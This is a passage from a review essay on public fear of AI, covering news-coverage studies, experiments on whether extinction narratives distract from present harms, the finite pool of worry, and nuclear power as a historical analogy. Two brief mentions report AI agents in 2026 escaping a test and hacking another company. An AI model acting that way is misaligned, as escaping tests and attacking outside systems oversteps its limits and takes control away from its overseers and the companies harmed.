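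To see what kind of danger the articles described, two people read 400 of the sentences about danger. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the sentences from before the launch and 64 per cent of those from after it. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent. Much of the growth came from sentences about particular misuses, such as fraud and abuse. The rest came from sentences that mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without naming any, and the share of these sentences roughly doubled.

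The figures for humanlike wording are less reliable. The two readers agreed on only about six in ten of these sentences. More than a fifth of the sentences from before the launch came from a harmless fad in which a website showed what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like at 50 or 60. The program also didn't check pronouns or product names, so it would miss an article that called a chatbot "she". And because many more articles appeared after the launch, the number of sentences in which AI thinks or speaks still rose from 190 to 1,011. An ordinary reader would therefore see such wording more often, even though it became less common within coverage of AI.

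Public concern rose sharply in Pew's surveys between 2022 and 2023, the same period as the coverage. The coverage may have contributed, but the public and the newspapers may have been reacting separately to ChatGPT, and Ryazanov and colleagues make no claim about cause. If the coverage did frighten people, most of what it added was about fraud and unspecified dangers, not thinking machines. Films might still affect how readers imagine those unspecified "AI risks", but the analysis can't show this because it covered the articles and not their readers.

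In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) looked for the ideas people use to make sense of AI. They analysed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024, and interviewed 57 people who work with AI, some in 2021 and the rest in 2023. They found three main debates: how developers should build AI, whether it is a tool or more of a humanlike "digital mind", and whether to slow its development down or speed it up.

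Anthis and colleagues separate the debate over whether AI has a mind from the debate over how fast to develop it. That makes sense, because a person can think AI is only a tool and still want to slow it down, for example because it helps fraudsters. They built this scheme from the material and did not test it, so it doesn't show how often people who see a mind in AI also want to slow it down. If the two views usually went together, that would partly support the claim that humanlike portrayals raise fear.

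### What people assume about science fiction

Many researchers believe films have shaped public fear. Freire and colleagues write in their introduction that decades of science fiction have reinforced the habit of seeing AI as human, but they cite no test of this. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in summer 2020 on the stories people commonly tell about AI. The scholars mentioned *The Terminator* more than any other film, followed by *2001*. They thought such stories mislead the public and draw attention away from present problems, and all considered it unhelpful to present AI as either a saviour or a menace.

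Chubb and colleagues say they studied what experts believe about stories, not the stories themselves. They interviewed no audiences, and their questions assumed that some stories were dominant. The interviews therefore show only that scholars in the field widely held this belief in 2020. The participants may also have assumed, as people commonly do, that stories influence others more than themselves. Ron Theusch, the truck driver, did much the same when he cited *The Terminator* but worried about his job.

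The interviews also give a more mixed picture than the critics do. Participants expected people to think first of surveillance and loss of privacy, along with robots and superintelligence (AI that surpasses people). One expected the future to be "more like Google than like The Terminator". If the participants were right, the public already worried about undramatic risks from AI as well as dramatic ones.

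Their view that the films distract people also depended on their belief that the danger wasn't real. Almost all of them considered superintelligence fiction, and one called the idea that AI could replace people "absolute nonsense". Those judgments look worse now. OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company in 2026, so a story about a machine getting out of control can't be dismissed just because it resembles a film.

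A proper test would show people versions of the same story in which the machine is either humanlike or faceless, and either hostile or helpful, and measure their fear of real AI that day and again some weeks later. Comparing the versions would show whether making the machine humanlike increases fear beyond the effect of its hostility. None of the studies above did this. Comparing countries is a weaker substitute. One of the scholars said that AI characters in Japanese stories are generally not murderous, but Japan differs from the West in many other ways that could affect how people feel about machines.

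### The failures people notice and the ones they miss

If frightening stories kept people from thinking about other risks, people would struggle to think of ordinary failures. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* tested this more directly than an opinion poll could. Each participant read about a situation involving an invented chatbot called Waso, such as asking it for a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy. Some read only the situation and had to say what might go wrong. Others also read what did go wrong, which in this case was that the recipe included a cereal containing nuts.

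People who had to think of a failure themselves mostly named ordinary ones. About 28 per cent of their answers mentioned poor output, and about 27 per cent mentioned made-up information. Hardly any mentioned criminals misusing the chatbot, developers collecting data improperly, or companies failing to explain what it can't do.

The study's design may explain the lack of answers about criminals. In most situations, participants had to imagine that they were using the chatbot, and few people would imagine themselves as the fraudster. The polls and the German ratings show that people do worry about criminal misuse when asked about it.

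The other failures are harder for users to see. Users can notice a false answer, but a chatbot's output rarely shows where its training data came from. In this sample, 93 per cent of participants had used generative AI, and those who had not raised improper data collection more often. One of these non-users described the technology as built on theft and plagiarism. Users seem to notice the problems they run into, as availability predicts. Trust may also play a part, because more than half of participants had only good things to say when explaining their opinion of AI's abilities, and one of them called it "non biased and fact based".

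Participants who read about a failure thought misuse by ordinary users was the most likely kind. Everyone who read about students using Waso to write their essays rated it very likely. People generally thought physical injury and death were less likely than other harms. We would not expect this if killer robots had shaped their expectations, although a question about recipes or homework would not bring killer robots to mind.

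The survey didn't ask which films or news stories participants had seen, so it can't rule out that dramatic stories make people overlook some failures. But it suggests that people overlook biased data or secretive developers simply because they never see them. If that is the main reason, people would keep overlooking these failures even if talk of extinction stopped.

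## Experiments on whether dramatic scenarios crowd out other concerns

Many critics of the AI industry think talk of extinction keeps people from noticing ordinary failures. The dispute sharpened in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay published the same month, argued that if the signatories really thought existing AI might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once.

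A few weeks later, Nature published the editorial that Price answered, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It gave two reasons to stop. Picturing AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings tech firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Such talk also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender wrote more about the people AI harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They called wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography the real threat.

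Critics still argue that dramatic scenarios crowd out other concerns. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (May 2026) reports Bender's view that AI companies point to future dangers to distract from the environmental destruction and labour exploitation behind their products. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a psychological effect, "public paralysis", in which people accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of averting an apocalypse.

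These critics make two different claims. The first is that people who hear about extinction become less concerned about present harms such as biased hiring software. The second is that concern about extinction takes up money, expertise and political time that institutions would otherwise give to present harms. Either could be true without the other. For example, voters might worry about both dangers while a parliamentary committee with time for one hearing chooses extinction. The *Nature* editors' two reasons are almost entirely about institutions, so evidence about individual worry can't refute them. Public paralysis is a claim about individuals, and researchers can test it by controlling who reads about extinction.

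### What happens when people read about extinction

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, in which Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

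In each experiment, three groups each read five headlines with opening lines. One group's headlines were about existential risks from AI, another's were about immediate risks, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone or political slant.

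Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in the second study participants separately rated likelihood (whether the outcome would occur within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). In the third study, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

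If the distraction hypothesis is right about individuals, people who read about extinction should rate immediate risks lower than people who read nothing. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a value below 0.05 significant, but Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three or four would pass that threshold by chance alone, so they adjusted the P values upwards to allow for the number of tests.

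| Rating | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability for existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability for existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability for existential harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability for immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability for immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
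| AI's capability for immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

People who read the headlines thought AI more capable of existential harm, as intended. Six of the seven results for immediate harms were increases. Only the increase in Study 1 was significant after adjustment, and it was the opposite of what distraction would produce.

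The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is the paper's best evidence for the distraction hypothesis. It missed the significance threshold by only 0.001, too little to justify ignoring it. A contrast effect could explain the drop, because a false news story may look trivial to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But Study 3, with more participants, found a slight increase. The studies differed in ways that could matter. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. The simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, a small effect even if real.

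A non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no effect. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers usually run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects larger than a chosen threshold. The article reports no such test, but the coefficient and P value in Study 3 can be used to calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval as a rough substitute. For the perceived impact of immediate harms, the interval runs from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. For their perceived likelihood, it runs from a drop of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.3. Study 3 therefore makes a large distraction effect from these headlines very unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

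In Study 3, all the groups rated immediate harms from AI as likelier than existential ones, and rated AI as more capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that the public is more concerned about immediate harms. That fits the polls, but none of the three questions was about how worried participants were or what they wanted the government to address first. AI already causes bias and misinformation, so it makes sense that people rated them as likelier within ten years than a catastrophe. Participants also rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally, which is hard to take literally. The German ratings of extinction and loneliness had the same problem.

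### What the experiments leave open

The participants read five headlines once and answered survey questions in the same sitting, while the critics are worried about years of films, speeches and front pages. Repetition could strengthen the effect, or people could get used to the warnings and stop reacting. The survey also took place two years before the escaped agents and insiders' warnings of 2026. Warnings of extinction might draw more attention now that they come with real incidents. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since.

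A more basic limitation is that the experiments measured people's judgments about immediate harms after researchers had brought those harms up. Distraction, in the ordinary sense, means that a subject doesn't come to mind unless somebody raises it. Someone preoccupied with killer robots can still give an opinion on biased hiring software when asked.

Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, how important they thought other social issues were and, in Study 2, whether they supported AI governance and policies. The article gives results only for capability, likelihood and impact, so it doesn't show whether extinction headlines change what people want done about present harms. It also focuses on whether concern about existential risk displaces concern about immediate harms. It gives little attention to the reverse effect,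 which some people who worry about extinction complain about.

The paper's title states that existential risk narratives "do not distract" from immediate harms. The evidence better supports Hoes's more careful statement, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

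An experiment on storytelling comes closer to testing what people think of unprompted. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared the harms named by a control group, a group given a speculative story, and a group that also discussed the story. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 types of harm. In the control group, 79 per cent of the answers fell into three types: worse health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and privacy violations.

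The researchers measured the variety of the answers with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more types. It was 2.33 in the control group, 2.93 with a story and 3.70 with a story and discussion. The control group's answers were as varied as if spread evenly over five types of harm, the story group's over about eight, and the discussion group's over 13. Only the discussion group mentioned cultural harms, political and civic harms, or violence carried out using technology.

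This shows that an imaginative story doesn't have to narrow people's view of what can go wrong. But the stories were about healthcare, not human extinction, and a film about a murderous robot may not have the same effect. Discussion also added more variety than the story did, perhaps because it gave people more time to think. People can also name a harm without caring much about it.

### Worry and attention

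The distraction hypothesis about individuals is a special case of an older idea in psychology, the "finite pool of worry", which holds that people can cope with only so many bad things at a time, so concern about one problem falls when concern about another rises. Climate Institute's *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change* credits the psychologist Elke Weber with coining the phrase in 2006. The idea gained attention after the 2008 financial crisis.

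Weber later helped to test the idea with Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) in *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*. They noted that there was still no conclusive evidence for it, and used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment, meaning an event outside the researchers' control that changes conditions for many people at once. If worry is finite, the sudden arrival of a frightening disease should have made people worry less about climate change.

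Sisco and colleagues distinguished worry from attention. Parents whose child falls seriously ill may read nothing about climate change for a month, yet be as worried about it as before. The researchers found that as COVID-19 cases and worries increased, people paid less attention to climate change and terrorism. Their worry about climate change did not fall in the same way, and if anything, worry about one threat seemed to increase worry about the other. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry was limited.

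A British study supports the conclusion about worry. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. It found little sign that their concern about climate change had diminished, and they considered climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19. Because the same people answered both times, the result can't be due to the second sample being more worried by nature. But everyone in Britain lived through the pandemic, so there was no comparison group, and concern about climate change might have been higher without it. Concern could also have dipped in the first weeks of the pandemic and recovered before June.

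*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's stress, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed. In some of the studies it cites, worry about climate change, online discussion of it, and attention to news about it fell during the pandemic. Others found that climate worry falls during armed conflicts. A threat may have to be as severe as a war in one's own country to reduce worry about other things, and headlines about AI are far less severe than that.

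This research suggests that the critics' claim that dramatic AI scenarios crowd out other concerns is stronger for attention than for worry. The ratings that Hoes and Gilardi collected resemble measures of worry, which mostly persisted during the pandemic. Nobody has run a comparable test of attention to AI's immediate harms, for example by tracking what people read, search for or talk about after a surge of stories about extinction.

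The finite pool of worry also poses a problem for the critics, because it would be more likely to reduce concern about extinction than to increase it. In the COVID-19 studies, the nearby threat drew attention away from the distant one. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) similarly treats war and climate change as sources of anxiety that differ in how immediate, tangible and personally significant they are. Among AI risks, fraud, job loss and deepfakes are the immediate and tangible ones, so if people's worry about AI is limited, these should push out extinction. That would fit The Argument's poll, in which belief that AI would wipe out humanity was almost unrelated to ranking AI as a top issue. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign messages and found that existential risk did worse than the other themes, so it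 may not be taking much of the public's energy.

A distant threat might still draw attention away from nearer ones if it is gripping enough. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, suggest that superintelligent AI has something like charisma, in the sociologist Max Weber's sense of the word. If so, it could attract more notice than its likelihood justifies. But the comparison with climate change and COVID-19 is limited, because those are separate subjects, while distant and immediate AI risks belong to the same one. A reader drawn to an article by a headline about extinction may also read about fraud there.

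### Whether one fear of AI feeds another

The affect heuristic predicts that a frightening story about AI will make people see all of AI's risks as greater, and the headline experiments offer some support. In Studies 1 and 3, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability for immediate harm by about half to two-thirds as much as they raised ratings of its capability for existential harm, measured on the five-point scale. The increase for immediate harm in Study 3 was not significant after adjustment. A factor analysis showed that participants treated existential and immediate risks as distinct, so they were not simply confusing the two. One explanation is that the headlines made them feel worse about AI in general.

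*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present harms can make other existential risks worse, even if no AI ever escapes control. For example, a public that no longer knows which news to believe might respond badly to a deadly pandemic. On this view, reducing misinformation also reduces existential risk. The paper presents this argument as a first step and leaves the size of the effect to later research, so it can't show how much existential risk a government would remove by dealing only with present harms.

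When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, made a political version of the argument. He said he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the fear had not come true for either individual opinion or the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

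### The claim about institutions

The fullest examination of the argument about institutions is a philosophical paper, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructs the argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. Risto Uuk, one of the seven who wrote it, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so the group is not neutral. But the paper sets out the argument step by step, which lets readers judge each step.

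In this version of the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets tech executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI. If it has these effects, then it distracts from the harms that AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect is real, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it distracts anyone.

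Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this growth than talk of extinction, because it could have both attracted investors and alarmed scientists. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

Tech executives are prominent in the debate too, but Swoboda and colleagues attribute this to their existing wealth and power. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also had great influence over policy, and they usually played risks down. This argument is a good reply to the claim that talk of extinction gave executives their influence, but a weaker one to the charge that they use such talk to look responsible, since an industry could do that while playing down the harms it already causes.

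Swoboda and colleagues argue that frightening people would be a risky way for companies to avoid regulation, since frightened voters and lawmakers tend to want more of it. They concede that companies could distract people by talking vaguely about future systems and explicitly dismissing present harms. As evidence that politicians still address current problems, they point to laws on issues such as deepfakes.

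They judge the distraction argument "largely unsupported", partly because interest in AI ethics, as measured by internet searches and funding for organisations that work on it, grew or held steady while concern about extinction rose. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because interest might have grown more without the talk of extinction. For example, if funding for research on biased AI rose from $10 million to $12 million a year but would otherwise have reached $20 million, the talk diverted $8 million. Hoes and Gilardi had a control group that read no headlines, but there is no such comparison for the 2023 statement. The burden of proof is on the critics, who claim that extinction talk causes neglect, so the lack of evidence counts against them, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

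The critics and their opponents also disagree about what would count as a distraction. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions that guests reached on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an interview show. They paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and checked whether one person could hold both. On existential risk, the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of pairs, compared with 37 per cent on jobs and 26 per cent on human relationships. Most of the dispute over existential risk was about forecasts and about cause and effect. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

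This matters to the distraction argument because attention is diverted only if it goes to something that deserves it less. Someone who shares LeCun's forecast will see a hearing on extinction as time taken from the victims of biased software, while someone who shares Yampolskiy's will think the hearing is overdue. Better evidence on whether one concern displaces another would not resolve that disagreement, although it might stop them from arguing about whether the public can worry about both risks at once.

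Some trade-offs would remain even if everyone agreed on the forecast. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of cleaning bias and toxic language out of training data, which is a sensible way to reduce present harms but might do nothing to prevent an AI from escaping control. A regulator with few technical specialists would also have to divide them between the two problems. Hiring more would ease the conflict only if enough qualified people were available, and companies and universities want the same people.

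## Nuclear power as a test case

The history of nuclear power can show what governments do over decades about a technology the public dreads, which ten-minute experiments cannot. People have rated nuclear power among the most dreaded technologies since the 1970s, and three famous accidents tested how governments would respond. But the history is easy to misread because fear of reactors and the cost of building them grew in the same years, and researchers still argue over which of the two stopped construction in the United States.

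### Answering fear with probabilities

In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1957 it published a study of a worst-case reactor accident. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that the study estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. The experts the commission polled put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, though the commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. The study became popular with opponents of nuclear power. When a congressional committee asked for an update in 1964, the estimated damage was greater because reactors had become larger.

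Officials then tried to estimate the odds of an accident. In 1974 Congress replaced the commission with a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), by a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen, broke accidents into steps. Starting from a burst cooling pipe, for example, the team asked whether the emergency cooling would work, and then whether the containment building would hold. They estimated how often each system fails from the failures of parts such as valves and pumps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling fails one time in 100 and the containment fails one time in ten. Multiplying the three gives one release of radiation in a million years.

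The study's summary put an American's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion, compared with one in 4,000 for a car crash. It also compared the risk from reactor accidents with the risk from meteorites.

Multiplying the odds of separate failures works only if the failures are independent and the list of failures is complete. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables of several safety systems at once. Shared causes like this make the real odds of a joint failure much higher than the product of the separate odds. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, objected that risk studies of this kind assume plant workers make far fewer mistakes than they do in practice.

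A review group reported in September 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study greatly understated how uncertain they were. In January 1979, ten weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the summary and called the study's peer review inadequate. *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Chilk, 1979) required NRC staff to attach the critical review whenever they sent out the study. On American television, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* presented this as the government admitting that some of its reassurance was unfounded.

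Even a perfect calculation would probably have persuaded few people, because it did not address what they imagined. Slovic (1994), in *Perception of Risk and the Future of Nuclear Power*, reports that before any famous accident, people who described a "typical reactor accident" gave accounts that resembled the aftermath of a nuclear war. The historian Spencer Weart, writing in the same journal issue, traces such images to the start of the century, when the chemist Frederick Soddy said that a man who unlocked the energy of atoms could destroy the Earth. In a 1930s horror film, a mad scientist had a deadly radium ray. Weart argues that people therefore understood the bombing of Hiroshima through images they already had, and that the bomb then made those images real. People came to associate the same images with reactors.

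Risk comparisons also ignored consent. Most people near a reactor had not chosen it, and in the rating studies the public saw very little benefit from nuclear power.

Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used the term "escalation of contingency" for the way public debate makes an unlikely accident seem more plausible than the experts who raised it intended (quoted in Dixon, *Scientists and Education*). Officials have to describe a meltdown even to reassure people that one is improbable. The 1979 film *The China Syndrome*, about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, dramatised the worst cases in the government's own early studies.

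In 1976 Weinberg wrote that public acceptance was "the question that we missed rather badly" and had become the most critical one for nuclear energy. Most Americans still favoured nuclear power at the time, and supporters outnumbered opponents three to one in the Harris poll, according to Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*. By October 1978 the ratio was two to one, and 56 per cent opposed a plant in their own community.

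### Three accidents and what followed

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from a reactor. The operators mistook the loss for a leak they already knew about, and part of the core melted. Nobody was injured. *The China Syndrome*, a film about safety problems at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days earlier, so nobody can separate its effect on the public from the accident's.

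The effect on opinion was large at first and then shrank. Before the accident, Americans who wanted more nuclear plants outnumbered those who did not by 26 points. The gap fell to one point just afterwards, recovered to 19 by August, and stood at 12 in January 1980. Beliefs about safety moved even less, with the share who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rising only two points between October 1978 and April 1979. Yet in three early polls, between half and three-quarters of people refused to call the accident a freak event, as signal value would predict.

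The government's response lasted longer. The NRC put resident inspectors on site, demanded more documents from builders, and changed safety rules while dozens of reactors were still under construction.

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned. The number of people it killed depends on whom one counts. The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* compares four estimates:

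| Estimated deaths | Source of the estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at most | Michael Shellenberger, a campaigner for nuclear power | Only deaths that can be traced directly to the accident count |
| 4,000 | Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN and other agencies | Only people in the most contaminated areas count |
| At least 27,000 | Lisbeth Gronlund, Union of Concerned Scientists | Tiny doses cause some cancers across a very large population |
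| 985,000 | A Russian publication of 2007 | Every death among the clean-up crews was due to the accident, and the excess applies to distant places too |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about 5,000. As The New Atlantis concludes, value judgments enter every such estimate, including the moderate ones, but some estimates are still better than others. The assumption behind the highest figure is plainly wrong, because some of 125,000 clean-up workers would have died within two decades anyway, whereas the dispute over tiny doses is legitimate.

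In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. According to The New Atlantis, the radiation was known by 2018 to have caused a few cancers among workers, one of them fatal, although nobody tracked the health of the homeless men whom subcontractors hired to clean up. By then, containing the damage had cost Japanese taxpayers $188 billion. After the accident, Japan stopped its reactors, Switzerland announced that it would phase out its own, and China suspended approvals for new ones.

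Germany went furthest in response to Fukushima, though the accident had harmed nobody there and the country faced no comparable tsunami risk. Angela Merkel's government had extended the working lives of Germany's 17 reactors only months earlier. After the accident it closed eight of them almost at once and set closing dates for the others, and the last three closed in April 2023. This is the clearest case of a government changing course after a distant accident, but it was also a return to an older policy. An earlier government that included the Green Party, which grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement, had passed a phase-out law in 2002. France, where the movement had no comparable party behind it, continued to get about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors. Public dread seems to have mattered most where a party was ready to act on it.

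### Why American utilities stopped building

Just Security (2025), an American law and policy site, cites a statistical analysis in which the 1979 Three Mile Island accident was associated with a 72 per cent decline in reactor construction worldwide. In the United States, however, orders collapsed after 1974, before the accident. Davis (2011), in *Prospects for Nuclear Power*, counted 54 reactors in operation and 197 on order in 1974. Utilities finished fewer than half of the 197, and every reactor running in the country in 2011 had been ordered before 1974.

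In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, written with Nathan Hultman, Koomey calculated that about 40 per cent of all reactor cancellations came before 1979. He mainly blames the economy. Demand for electricity grew by about 7 per cent a year until the oil shock of 1973, and by about 3 per cent a year afterwards. Utilities like to have 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than they need at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35 per cent more. Interest rates reached about 20 per cent around 1980, a heavy burden for a project that borrows billions and earns nothing until it is finished. Koomey accepts that the accident delayed plants already under construction and made them more expensive, but doubts that utilities would have ordered many new ones without it.

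Costs rose at the same time, and the studies disagree about why. This table shows "overnight" costs per kilowatt of capacity, adjusted for inflation. Overnight costs exclude interest during construction.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build a US reactor | 5 years (ordered in the 1950s) | 14 years (ordered in the 1970s) |
| Cost in the United States | About $1,000 (1960s) | Nearly $11,000 (finished after 1979) |
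| Cost in France | $1,000 (1970s) | $2,300 (1990s) |
| Cost in South Korea | About $3,500 (begun in 1972) | About $1,700 (begun in 1997) |

The American and Korean costs come from a study of 349 reactors in seven countries. The Breakthrough Institute, the organisation behind the study, favours nuclear power. Its summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, concludes that nuclear power does not inherently become more expensive and that the United States is an outlier. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* that overnight costs leave out interest, a large expense when construction takes 14 years, and that the study used data selectively.

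In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke sides with the Breakthrough study, which found that reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident and completed afterwards had median costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. He blames rules that changed during construction and forced builders to tear out finished work. The comparison can't isolate the accident's effect, though, because the later plants were also built in years of high inflation and weak demand.

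The most detailed accounting comes from Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. They split the cost of one standard reactor design into 61 items and tracked each from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 per cent of the increase, rather than the reactor's own hardware. They then modelled the cost of the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, up to 2017. About 30 per cent of its increase came from safety staff interfering with work on site. The rest came from redesign, some of it also for safety, and from slower work, for reasons such as missing tools. One survey found that craft workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours. Direct work on the containment made up only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost, so the split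 may differ for other parts of the plant.

So regulation raised costs, though it was far from the only cause. As Koomey points out, some of the tightening was justified after a partial meltdown, and a rule that engineers would have wanted anyway can't be blamed on fear.

Reactor orders collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident did not cause the collapse, but fear may still have contributed. According to Pielke, the number of official guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Communities were already challenging plants in court, and a 1971 ruling forced new environmental rules on 88 reactors that were under construction or awaiting permission. Polls from those years show majority support for nuclear power, so the pressure came more from organised opponents and judges than from a frightened public.

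At least one plant closed because of local fear. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was complete and connected to the grid but had never sold any electricity when New York's governor and the utility shut it in 1989, over worries about how residents would escape an accident.

### Counting the harm done by the response

When governments avoid a dreaded technology, its substitute may kill more people. Germany is the best-studied example. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to predict how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports made up most of the missing electricity. They estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the phase-out cost society about $12 billion a year, mostly through those deaths. Even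 the highest estimates of the savings from avoided accidents and nuclear waste were far smaller than this cost.

The figure relies on an assumed death rate per unit of pollution, applied to a very large population, as Gronlund's figure for Chernobyl does for radiation. One reason to accept the pollution figure but not Gronlund's is that researchers have much better evidence about people breathing ordinary levels of soot than about tiny doses of radiation. A more serious objection is that the calculation assumes wind and solar power would have grown just as much without the phase-out. Supporters saw the phase-out and the growth of renewables as a single policy, and Germany might have built less renewable power if it had kept its reactors. If so, the phase-out killed fewer people than the estimate implies.

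Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019) studied the rise in Japan's electricity prices when imported fossil fuel replaced nuclear power. People used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The economists attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices in 21 large cities with 28 per cent of the population, and concluded that halting the reactors had killed more people than the accident. That conclusion depends on whether the accident's toll includes deaths linked to the evacuation and its aftermath. Radiation killed hardly anyone, but the official count of evacuation-related deaths in Fukushima prefecture has passed 2,000. That is more than the estimate for the 21 cities, although scaling the estimate up to the whole country would give about 4,600. The government also urged people to save electricity, so prices may not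 explain all of the fall in heating.

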